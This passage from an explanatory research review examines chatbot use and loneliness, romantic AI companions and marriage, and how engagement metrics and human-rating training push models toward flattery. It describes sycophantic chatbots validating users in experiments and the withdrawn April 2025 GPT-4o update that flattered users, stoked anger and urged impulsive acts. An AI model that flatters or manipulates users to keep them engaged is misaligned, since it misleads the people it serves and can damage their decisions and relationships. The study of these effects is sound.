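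The fall in satisfaction is small, at 0.19 points, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main one. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the result shows the effect of sycophancy rather than the effect of using AI at all. Even the neutral chatbot was unlike most commercial products. Language models tend to flatter by default, so the researchers used a second step to remove validating phrases from its answers. They also chose dilemmas in which approval could do damage, such as whether to end a friendship. An assistant used mostly for questions about spreadsheets would have fewer chances to flatter its users.

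People nevertheless seem to like sycophancy. In the last of the five studies, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. If companies train models on such choices, they may reward agreeableness that later makes human company less satisfying.

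Each conversation in the choice study lasted only three turns, so the study measured first impressions. People's preference for the sycophantic chatbot might not last a month, because the appeal of a warm chatbot can fade.

### Warm chatbots over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied this kind of change in 2,028 British adults (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth by adding a fixed pattern to the numbers the model computes while it writes, or subtracting it from them. Adding the pattern made the chatbot joke, disclose things about itself and show interest in a relationship, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant.

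In the first session, people found warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. People with warm chatbots were still 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was about 6 points stronger. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

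Kirk and colleagues describe a pattern of wanting something more while liking it less, which psychologists also observe in addiction. It appeared in 23% of participants. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The figure was one more for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political conversations with a cold one.

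None of this had affected people's social health, a combination of loneliness and social connectedness, by the end of the month. The estimated difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.10, so any harm from warmth over four weeks was probably very small. The comparison can't show whether AI use itself is harmful, because both groups used AI for the same length of time. A growing wish for AI companionship might also take months or years to displace contact with other people.

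In a second trial, 1,506 people each had one conversation with a chatbot and were surveyed a month later. A single conversation with a warm chatbot had no clear effect on their wish for AI companionship, so the increase seems to require repeated use. Companies that test a model's social effects in single conversations could therefore miss it.

### Whom people want to confide in

In another trial, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned participants to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. These differences had no significant effect on the main outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier and socialised less,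 but they chose the extra use themselves, and lonely people may have had more time or reason to talk to it.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less across the whole trial. There was no group without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway, for instance because of the time of year.

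The same trial does provide some evidence that personal conversations with AI change whom people want to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% among people assigned to personal conversations and by 5.4% among those who could talk about anything, but hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. Because participants were assigned to these groups at random, personality is unlikely to explain the difference.

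Shi and colleagues argue that people often start such conversations without planning to. For example, a worker might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is for, and get a sympathetic reply. People who first use AI instead of asking others for practical help may therefore later turn to it for emotional support too. But a stated preference doesn't show that people had fewer conversations with each other. The results are also mixed. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to use chatbots socially for five weeks. Participants became more attached to the chatbot, but they also reported liking time with other people more. The study was small and exploratory, and the comparison group had no assigned daily task.

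### Can a chatbot make people less lonely?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt less lonely immediately after talking to a chatbot. Online workers spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who used the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The 2023 experiment used a version of GPT-3, so a current model might do better.

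The experiment compared the chatbot with a stranger typing in the same kind of chat window. A chatbot that matches a stranger may still be a poor substitute for a friend. The groups were also small, with 54 people using the chatbot and 46 talking to a person, so the experiment could not show that the two were equally good.

In a second experiment, people talked to a chatbot for about 15 minutes a day for a week, and it consistently reduced their loneliness. This suggests that the benefit is more than novelty, though a week is short. The researchers measured loneliness just before and after each conversation, so they could have missed a longer-term effect. A chatbot could relieve loneliness for a while but also make someone less likely to seek company, leaving them lonelier overall. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's moods just after a conversation, but the improvement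 shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional or social health.

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, an AI companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they perceived on their relationships.

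The Replika trial was too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. With two groups of about 78 people, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The loneliness effect that Zhao and colleagues found is less than a quarter of that. The trial is good evidence against a large effect of light use, but it could easily have missed a small one.

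The Replika users did report a stronger desire for company and support in the first two weeks, though not at the end of the study. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek people out, but agreeing with the statement "I want or need company right now" could also be a sign of loneliness.

Replika did not prove especially hard to give up. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. However, these participants had not sought out a companion, and people who choose one for themselves may be much more likely to keep using it.

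### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and to use them more for companionship. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being.

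Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an association into steps, to ask whether less human contact explained the lower well-being. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation less time with others went with about 0.14 lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through human contact:

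0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

The researchers conclude that heavier chatbot users are worse off mainly because they have less contact with other people. But in their estimates, reduced contact accounts for less than a third of the total association between chatbot use and lower well-being. The rest is a direct association of 0.06, which is not statistically significant.

The analysis also cannot establish that chatbots reduced people's contact with others. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, with a single question, so they do not know whether it had fallen. Suppose a man moves to a new city for work. He sees fewer people, becomes unhappy, and starts talking to Character.AI in the evenings. A woman with an active social life might instead neglect her friends for a chatbot and become unhappy as a result. Both would have high chatbot use, little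 human contact and low well-being at the second survey, and the mediation analysis would treat them the same way.

Adjusting for people's well-being a year earlier accounts for some lasting differences between them, but not for events during the year, such as a move, a breakup or an illness. Chatbot use at the first survey had no clear direct association with later well-being. When the researchers simulated use at points between the two surveys, the association with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use. Recent events that affected both chatbot use and well-being could explain this, but so could chatbots having only short-lived effects.

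Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues correct for these differences, but they do not know what happened to the people who dropped out.

### Does loneliness come first?

More frequent surveys can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. They surveyed them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Their answer depended on how they measured loneliness.

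Folk and Dunn found that increases in social chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure changes less from survey to survey, so a year may have been too short to detect an effect. The single-question result may also be a chance finding. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

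These results make it more likely that the association in the Character.AI panel arises partly because lonely people turn to chatbots. They also don't rule out a cycle in which loneliness leads people to use AI, which then makes them lonelier. Either way, a simple comparison of users with non-users would exaggerate the harm chatbots do.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in whom they followed, what they compared and when they measured the result.

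| Study | Participants | Comparison | Duration | Social result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users | Fourteen days without AI and one day | 2 weeks | More contact and less loneliness without AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 Americans | Sycophantic and neutral chatbots | 3 weeks | Lower satisfaction, same time with others |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | Warm and cold chatbots | 4 weeks | No clear difference in social health |
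| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Different topics and ways of talking | 4 weeks | No significant effect of assigned use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Replika and word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference in loneliness |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 296 online workers | Chatbot, person, YouTube or nothing | 15 minutes | Less loneliness straight afterwards |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users | Heavier and lighter users | About a year | Heavier users spent less time with people |
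| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults | Changes in use and in loneliness | A year | Depends on the measure of loneliness |

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time with others, while Zhao and colleagues found more contact when people stopped using AI. Comparing two groups that spend the same time with chatbots would not reveal lost contact if the chatbots displaced the same amount in both. The trials by Kirk and Fang share this limitation with Ibrahim's study.

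The Replika trial included a group without a companion chatbot, but it added only ten minutes of Replika use a day, and both groups could have kept using ChatGPT for everything else. Zhao and colleagues took away AI assistants that people already used routinely. A small effect from stopping those assistants is therefore compatible with no detectable effect from adding Replika.

Differences in duration and timing explain why De Freitas and colleagues found a benefit where others did not. A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening even if it does nothing for a person's friendships over a month. Participants assigned to do nothing also had to avoid people and devices for 15 minutes, whereas a lonely person without a chatbot can usually call someone. The experiment therefore shows that talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness more than sitting alone does, but not that it helps more than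 what people would otherwise have done.

Heavier AI users are often lonelier in surveys, but when researchers assign people to different kinds of AI, most differences in social health are small or absent. Who takes part probably explains much of this gap. People who choose to spend hours with a chatbot may already have been lonely. Or they may be the people whom chatbots harm most, and trials of ordinary adults include too few of them to show it.

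The evidence on who is most at risk is also mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. But sycophancy did not have larger effects on people with weaker social ties in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. Guingrich and Graziano likewise found that psychologically vulnerable people did not report greater social effects, though that group had only 31 people.

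These differences in design do not explain why people in Zhao's experiment became less lonely without any improvement in mood or general well-being. Loneliness may change sooner than mood or well-being, or participants may have reported the change they expected a break from AI to produce. A repeat of the experiment lasting several months, with phone records or other measures of contact that don't depend on memory, would help distinguish these explanations.

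None of these studies tested whether AI use affects whether people date or form couples. Zhao's participants described asking friends, relatives and colleagues for help. Losing those conversations can make someone lonelier, but it need not make them less likely to find a partner, unless they would have met one through those people.

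## Do romantic AI companions keep people from forming couples?

No study has measured an effect of romantic AI companions on marriages or births. Nor has anyone followed single people to see whether those with an AI partner take longer to find a human one. The evidence consists of surveys of how many people use AI this way, interviews with a few of them, and questionnaires about their wish to marry. This evidence makes it plausible that AI companions keep some people from looking for a partner and help others find one.

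### How many people have an AI partner?

The most widely quoted figures come from two American organisations, the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies. The latter's *Counterfeit Connections* (2025) reports that 19% of American adults said they had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. *Artificial connections*, a journal article from the same team, uses a sample of 2,969 adults recruited to fill national quotas. Dolan (2025) writes in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* that use was most common among young men and that more frequent users reported more depression.

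A second report, *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), is based on a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Respondents rated how often they had chatted with a romantic AI companion that acts like a committed partner, on a four-point scale from "never" to "often". Fifteen percent chose "often", and the researchers call them regular users. The scale did not define "often", but the researchers take it to mean at least once a month.

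Other polls give very different figures, partly because their questions differ. Fike's *Men Are Flirting With AI Chatbots More Than You Think, Survey Reveals* (2026) reports a Talker Research poll that asked about flirting. Vantage Point, a counselling practice, asked people to classify their relationship with AI, according to The Independent. Verasight's *Nearly all Americans are unlikely to consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) covers what people would consider doing, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) covers companionship of any kind.

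| Survey | Americans asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage Point, in The Independent | Adults | Had an "intimate or romantic" relationship with AI | 28% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Adults | Have chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Aged 18–30, with a partner | Often chat with one | 15% |
| Talker Research, in Fike | Men; women | Have had flirty conversations with a chatbot | 15%; 8% |
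| Gallup, in Willoughby and colleagues | Aged 18–28 | Used AI as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
| Verasight | Adults | Likely to consider AI as a romantic partner | 8% |
| Pew Research Center | Under 30 | Use chatbots for companionship | 7% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Adult internet users | Used AI for romantic chat in the past six months | about 2% |

IBTimes UK's *Are Teens Falling in Love With AI?* reports that 19% of American high school students said they "or a friend" had used AI for a romantic relationship. The share who had done so themselves could be much lower. It would be about 4% if each student was thinking of four friends as well as themselves and such relationships were spread at random.

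Pew's figure is half that of Willoughby and colleagues, and the way the researchers found their respondents is a more likely reason than the wording of their questions. Willoughby and colleagues used panels supplied by the survey firm Qualtrics, whose members sign up to take surveys. Pew's figure comes from the survey of 5,119 adults behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), and Pew recruits its main panel offline by random sampling. Wording can't easily explain the gap because Pew asked about companionship, a broader category than romance, so its figure should be the higher of the two. Some people, though, may think of an AI girlfriend as entertainment and not report it as companionship.

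Some people who sign up for surveys ("opt-in" respondents) answer carelessly to get the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), 10% of 11,114 opt-in respondents said they had visited the International Space Station. Careless respondents are especially likely to claim to be under 30. In an earlier Pew Research Center test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

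A few such people can greatly inflate the figure for a rare behaviour. Suppose 10% of the respondents in *Secret Soulmates* chose "often" whatever the question. The true share among the other 90% would then be about 6% (5 ÷ 90), close to Pew's figure. Willoughby and colleagues tried to remove careless respondents, for instance by telling people to select a particular answer, but Mercer notes that many attention checks of this kind miss most careless respondents. The sample also looks odd, because about 15% of respondents described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual and 19% fell outside the White, Black, Hispanic and Asian groups. Both shares are well above what one would expect among young Americans.

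Both institutes exist partly to promote marriage. The Wheatley Institute says its work fortifies "the key institutions of family, religion, and constitutional government". This aim affects how they present their numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. *Secret Soulmates* calls AI romance "counterfeit" before giving any results, and a heading in its summary states that AI partners "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", although the text below it says the direction of cause is unclear. Some figures also differ between the summary and the main text. For example, the share of regular users who find it easier to discuss their feelings with AI than with real people is 68% in one and 88% in the other.

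### Unstable relationships among users

Willoughby and colleagues found that 9% of their sample often both chatted and roleplayed with an AI partner. After adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, they estimated that 28% of these heavy users had a highly stable relationship, compared with 42% of the rest of the sample. Heavy users were also less likely to report good communication (74% against 82%), but they were more likely to be highly satisfied with their relationship (57% against 49%) and reported slightly more sex with their human partners.

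*Simulated Soulmates*, an Institute for Family Studies article by three of the researchers, reports a 46% fall in stability. This figure refers to the odds, or the number of stable relationships for each unstable one, which drop from 0.74 to 0.39. The share of people in a highly stable relationship falls by a third.

Even a third would be a large effect if AI caused it. But as with loneliness, the relationship trouble may come before the chatbot use. For example, a woman whose boyfriend has stopped listening to her might start talking to a chatbot in the evenings.

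AI companions could even make users' relationships look less stable on average by preventing break-ups, because everyone in the sample still had a partner. If a companion comforts a man enough that he stays in a relationship he would otherwise have left, the survey counts that shaky relationship, while similar ones without AI have ended and are not counted.

Careless answers could also explain the mixed results. Questions about stability usually ask how often a couple has thought about splitting up. Someone who picks high answers throughout would report frequent AI use, high satisfaction, frequent sex and an unstable relationship, which is roughly what Willoughby and colleagues found. They attribute this to a "fragile satisfaction" that AI gives users by letting them avoid difficult conversations. That is possible, but a single survey can't test it.

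Surveying the same couples several times would show whether relationships become less stable after one partner starts using AI, or were already in trouble. Paying randomly chosen users to stop would give better evidence. Product changes can also provide evidence. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, describe a woman whose companion on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, began refusing intimate conversation after a safety update. If an update affects one chatbot and not its rivals, researchers could compare how their users fare afterwards.

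None of this would show whether AI keeps people from forming couples, because everyone in *Secret Soulmates* already had a partner. Testing that would require a large trial that starts with single people. For example, if 20% of single people normally find a partner within a year and an AI companion reduces this to 18%, a trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

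Researchers would also have to decide what to compare companions with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparison with two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. Researchers could test the first comparison by taking companions away and the second by giving people different versions of a companion. A companion could be harmful compared with a more responsibly designed one and still leave its users better off than they would be with none.

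### A substitute for a partner

According to the substitution hypothesis, an AI partner gives people enough of what they want from a human partner that they put less effort into finding one. Dating takes time and money and often ends in rejection, and many people put up with this because they dislike being alone. A companion that makes being alone more pleasant weakens that motive. It may also make people choosier. Suppose a single man goes on 5% fewer first dates because of his companion, and is 5% less likely to want to see each woman again. His chance of forming a couple falls by nearly 10%, since 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90.

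One of the 16 young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed compared the people he met to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which he considered "the perfect model". Another said that her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Knox and colleagues also argue that human relationships often end, after which people look for a new partner, but a relationship with an AI companion has no natural end.

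People who use an AI companion as a substitute for love may still marry. One 20-year-old woman told Chen and Hiniker that she could now accept a loveless marriage chosen by her family, because she felt she had already experienced an ideal relationship with her AI companion. If she marries, the companion's effect on her will not be visible in marriage statistics.

Malcolm and Naufal made a similar argument about pornography. But *Use of pornography among single men is linked to an increased desire* (Ellwood, 2020) describes a study by Samuel Perry in which single men who used more pornography wanted marriage more. Men with a stronger interest in sex may want both pornography and marriage. Likewise, the people who most want a partner may be the keenest users of AI companions, in which case comparing users with non-users could hide a real substitution effect.

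### Practice for a partner

The practice hypothesis predicts that romantic AI companions help people form couples. Someone who has never dated can use a companion to rehearse flirting, disagreeing or talking about feelings, and may then approach people with more confidence. Koike, Loughnan and colleagues (2020), in *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?*, found that people in Japan wanted to play such games partly to develop social skills, but this doesn't show that playing improves those skills.

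One of Chen and Hiniker's participants called her summer with Replika "a trial run". The chatbot kept telling her to go and talk to people, and she says this helped her make friends when she started college. Another learned to tell a boyfriend straight away when he had upset her. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, which defined companion users broadly, nearly four in ten of them said AI had helped with problems in their romantic or sexual relationships. Such advice is different from rehearsal, but it could also help couples form or last.

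Rehearsing with an AI partner leaves out some of the hardest parts of dating. The AI rarely turns anyone down and never needs comforting. One participant said she found it harder to comfort other people after so much validation from her chatbot. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a sycophantic chatbot makes conversations with humans seem like more effort.

These interviews can't show which effect is more common. Chen and Hiniker recruited largely through online communities for users of AI companions, and someone who practised for a few months and then found a girlfriend has little reason to stay in those communities. A trial could test the two hypotheses because they predict different results. If companions work as practice, the benefit should be greatest for inexperienced people and should last after they stop using them. If companions work as substitutes, people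 should date more once they give them up.

### Marriage intentions in China

*Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Chinese survey that found signs of both effects. Jia-Lin Zhao and four co-authors surveyed 503 people, 321 of them women, who had been in a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year. They first recruited players of romance games such as *Light and Night* and *Mr. Love: Queen's Choice*, who then recruited others.

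The more time people spent with their virtual partner, the closer they felt to it and the more real the relationship seemed to them. People with these feelings were less inclined to marry, and many wished that the character could be real. But people who spent more time with the character also tended to feel happier and more competent in the relationship, and those who did viewed marriage more favourably and were more confident that they could achieve it. Players who were more immersed in the game endorsed traditional marriage norms more strongly, although the researchers had expected them to care less about social norms. Several of these links, including the one between emotional closeness and being less inclined to marry, were stronger among men.

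The study is good evidence that one pastime can have both associations, but it provides little evidence about their causes. People who already have doubts about marriage may become more attached to a virtual partner, and confident people may feel competent both in the game and in life. Everyone in the sample had a virtual partner, so there were no non-users for comparison. Most characters in such games also follow a script, whereas a chatbot can respond to whatever its user says. This might strengthen both the user's attachment and the practice they get.

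Stated intentions also don't show whether people go on to marry or have children. In *From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 612 game players about their desire for children, but not whether they later had any. A few people do treat a virtual partner as a spouse. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes a Japanese woman's symbolic wedding to an AI version of a game character, arranged by a planner who holds about one such ceremony a month. That is too few to noticeably affect the number of marriages in Japan.

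### How large could the effect be?

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Assume that 15% of single young adults use romantic companions, and that use lowers their chance of forming a couple in a given year by 10%. Couple formation then falls by

0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%

Both numbers are assumptions. The 15% comes from *Secret Soulmates*, which surveyed only people with partners, and may be too high. Nobody has measured the 10%. The table shows the fall in couple formation for other values.

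| Share who use a companion | Chance falls by 5% | Chance falls by 10% | Chance falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 7% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 15% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% |

If practising with a companion helps some users find a partner, the overall drop in couple formation is smaller. Suppose 15% use companions, and two-thirds of them become 10% less likely to find a partner while the other third become 10% more likely. Couple formation would then fall by only 0.5%.

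The calculation also leaves out the people whom users would have met. Because a couple needs two willing people, a drop in willingness among both men and women has a larger effect. If use is equally common among men and women, and each user is 10% less willing to pair up, average willingness on each side falls to 98.5% of what it was. If people meet at random, the share of meetings that lead to a couple falls to 97% of its former level (0.985 × 0.985). The loss is then 3% instead of 1.5%, and some of those who miss out have never used an AI companion. However, a woman whose potential partner stops dating may meet someone else later. If single men outnumber single women locally, a few men giving up dating might hardly reduce the number of couples. The true figure could therefore be above or below 1.5%, even before counting any influence that users have on their friends' habits.

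A lower yearly chance of finding a partner may also delay couples more than it reduces their number. Someone with a 20% chance each year waits five years on average. If using a companion lowered that chance to 18%, the average wait would be about seven months longer. After ten years, 86% of users would have found a partner, compared with 89% of non-users. If 15% of people used companions, about 0.5% fewer people would have found a partner by then than if nobody used them.

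If births fell in proportion to couples, a permanent 1.5% reduction in the number of couples would lower the American fertility rate from 1.57 to about 1.55. This calculation ignores how long couples last, which also affects how many there are. If AI companions actually caused as much instability in existing relationships as the comparison in *Secret Soulmates* suggests, the extra break-ups could matter more than the couples that never formed.

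## How does an AI system come to be optimised for engagement?

Companies deliberately optimise some AI systems for engagement by scoring content on how likely people are to click, watch or come back. Chatbots can come to behave much like these systems without an engagement target, because companies train them on answers that people approve of and then release the versions that users like. It is uncertain how strongly this affects current chatbots, since most of the evidence comes from the companies.

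### How a feed chooses the next video

A recommender system is software that decides what to show each user next. It usually narrows an enormous catalogue to a few thousand candidates and then scores each one. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to click on the item, watch it to the end or come back the next day. The company gives each action a weight, and the score is the weighted sum:

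score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + (w₃ × p₃)

Each p is a predicted probability and each w is its weight. The table shows an invented example with three videos.

| | Weight | Celebrity clip | Serial with a cliffhanger | Guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Chance of watching to the end | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Chance of returning tomorrow | 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
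| Score without the chance of returning | | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Score with the chance of returning | | 2.50 | 3.19 | 2.58 |

If the company counts only clicks and watching, the celebrity clip ranks first. If it also counts returning, the serial ranks first, the guitar lesson second and the clip last. The serial comes out ahead because the formula gives the same score to a viewer who comes back to practise a chord as to one who comes back to find out who was shot. The formula also has no term for what the viewer would otherwise have done that evening, such as seeing a friend.

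### A longer horizon with the same goal

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, ranks content with a weighted sum of this kind. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how the company extended it beyond immediate actions. They argue that chasing immediate engagement alone can make people less likely to return. Their ideal objective for each user is to maximise the expected value of

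Σ γᵗ × Rₜ

Here Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back or stays active within a set time after recommendation t, and 0 otherwise. γ is at most 1, and later returns count for less when it is below 1. A benefit to the user affects this sum only if it affects whether they return or stay active.

Users' return visits are hard to train on because they come late and nobody can tell which image caused them. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicts later use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked what distinguished the roughly 4% who were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Their model could tell a user who made this change from one who did not 65% to 70% of the time when shown one of each.

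The amount people browsed was a poor predictor of their later use. After the researchers adjusted for how many images people had seen, light browsing across many topics predicted less later use, while saving images and following one image to similar ones predicted more.

Pinterest then rewarded recommendations that led to saves and downloads later in a visit, penalised images that people opened and closed within about a second, and favoured topics that were new to the user. In a month-long test, the penalty raised total time in the app by 0.35%, or about six seconds a day for someone who spends half an hour there daily. The reward for later saves and downloads raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. A company can accumulate many such gains over the years.

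Some of these changes probably helped users. People hid and reported fewer images once the penalty was in place, and some may be glad that their feed introduced them to a new hobby. But the main measures of success were visits, minutes and active users. "Long-term" here means days or weeks, which is too short to show whether the changes affected people's chances of finding a partner.

The first version of the penalty used the same one-second threshold for everyone, and overall results in the main feed improved. Pinterest measured for longer and found that less active users were becoming less engaged and returning less, so it gave them a shorter threshold. It found this problem because it was tracking returns, but none of its measures would have shown it if the same users had started seeing less of their friends.

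### How human ratings can produce flattery

A chat model starts out by learning to predict text. Developers then show it examples of good answers and, in a further stage called reinforcement learning, have it write answers that they score. Training makes answers with high scores more likely. Many of the scores come from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

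P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two answers.

Suppose a woman asks whether to skip a friend's wedding because the friend forgot her birthday. Answer A supports skipping it, and answer B suggests ringing the friend first. If 60% of raters prefer A, the formula puts its score about 0.41 above B's. Reinforcement learning then raises the expected score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the size of that penalty, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 58, so a model that originally gave the two answers equally often would give the agreeable one 98% of the time.

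Real training stops short of this theoretical optimum, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. No one in the example was trying to increase engagement. The raters compared two answers, and nobody checked whether the woman went to the wedding or was still friends with the bride a year later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training for approval fails on personal questions because the outcomes that matter appear late and are hard to attribute to any one answer, so developers train on the signals they have. Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish between giving people what they want now and helping them want what they would choose on reflection. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit may still be pleased to be offered a cigarette.

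Human ratings need not lead to flattery. A company can tell its raters to mark down unjustified agreement, or combine their ratings with other scores that reward accuracy. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets, as in a recommender system.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

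OpenAI has not published how it weighted the signals, but invented numbers show how users' ratings can outweigh the main signal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If users' ratings have half the weight of the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, at 1.05 to 1.00. If both signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.4 to 1.3, even though the main signal still gives the honest answer the higher score.

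The update had also passed OpenAI's checks before release. These included an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and released the model because of the positive results. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

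According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the winning version did well because people came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was sycophantic, but managers released it anyway to prioritise engagement. This is compatible with OpenAI's own account, since the company measured patterns of use among other things, but the investigation gives return visits a larger role in the decision.

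The technology newsletter Platformer reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement, and that OpenAI then spent much of the second half of 2025 trying to raise engagement again without bringing back the old problems. If so, sycophancy had been increasing use of ChatGPT. That fits the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people were more likely to choose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot. But OpenAI made other changes to ChatGPT during those months, so some of the drop may have had other causes.

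### Choosing versions can work like training

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares A/B testing to reinforcement learning, which keeps changes to a model that raise its score. A company that releases only the updates that keep users coming back does the same, with return visits as the score, whatever the updates were meant to do.

Suppose a company tries 20 small changes in a year, none of them intended to affect how often people return. Their effects on the return rate are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5%. If the company keeps only the changes that raise the rate, it will keep about ten, with an average gain of 0.4% each. If the tests measure the effects exactly and the gains add up, the return rate will rise by about 4% over the year.

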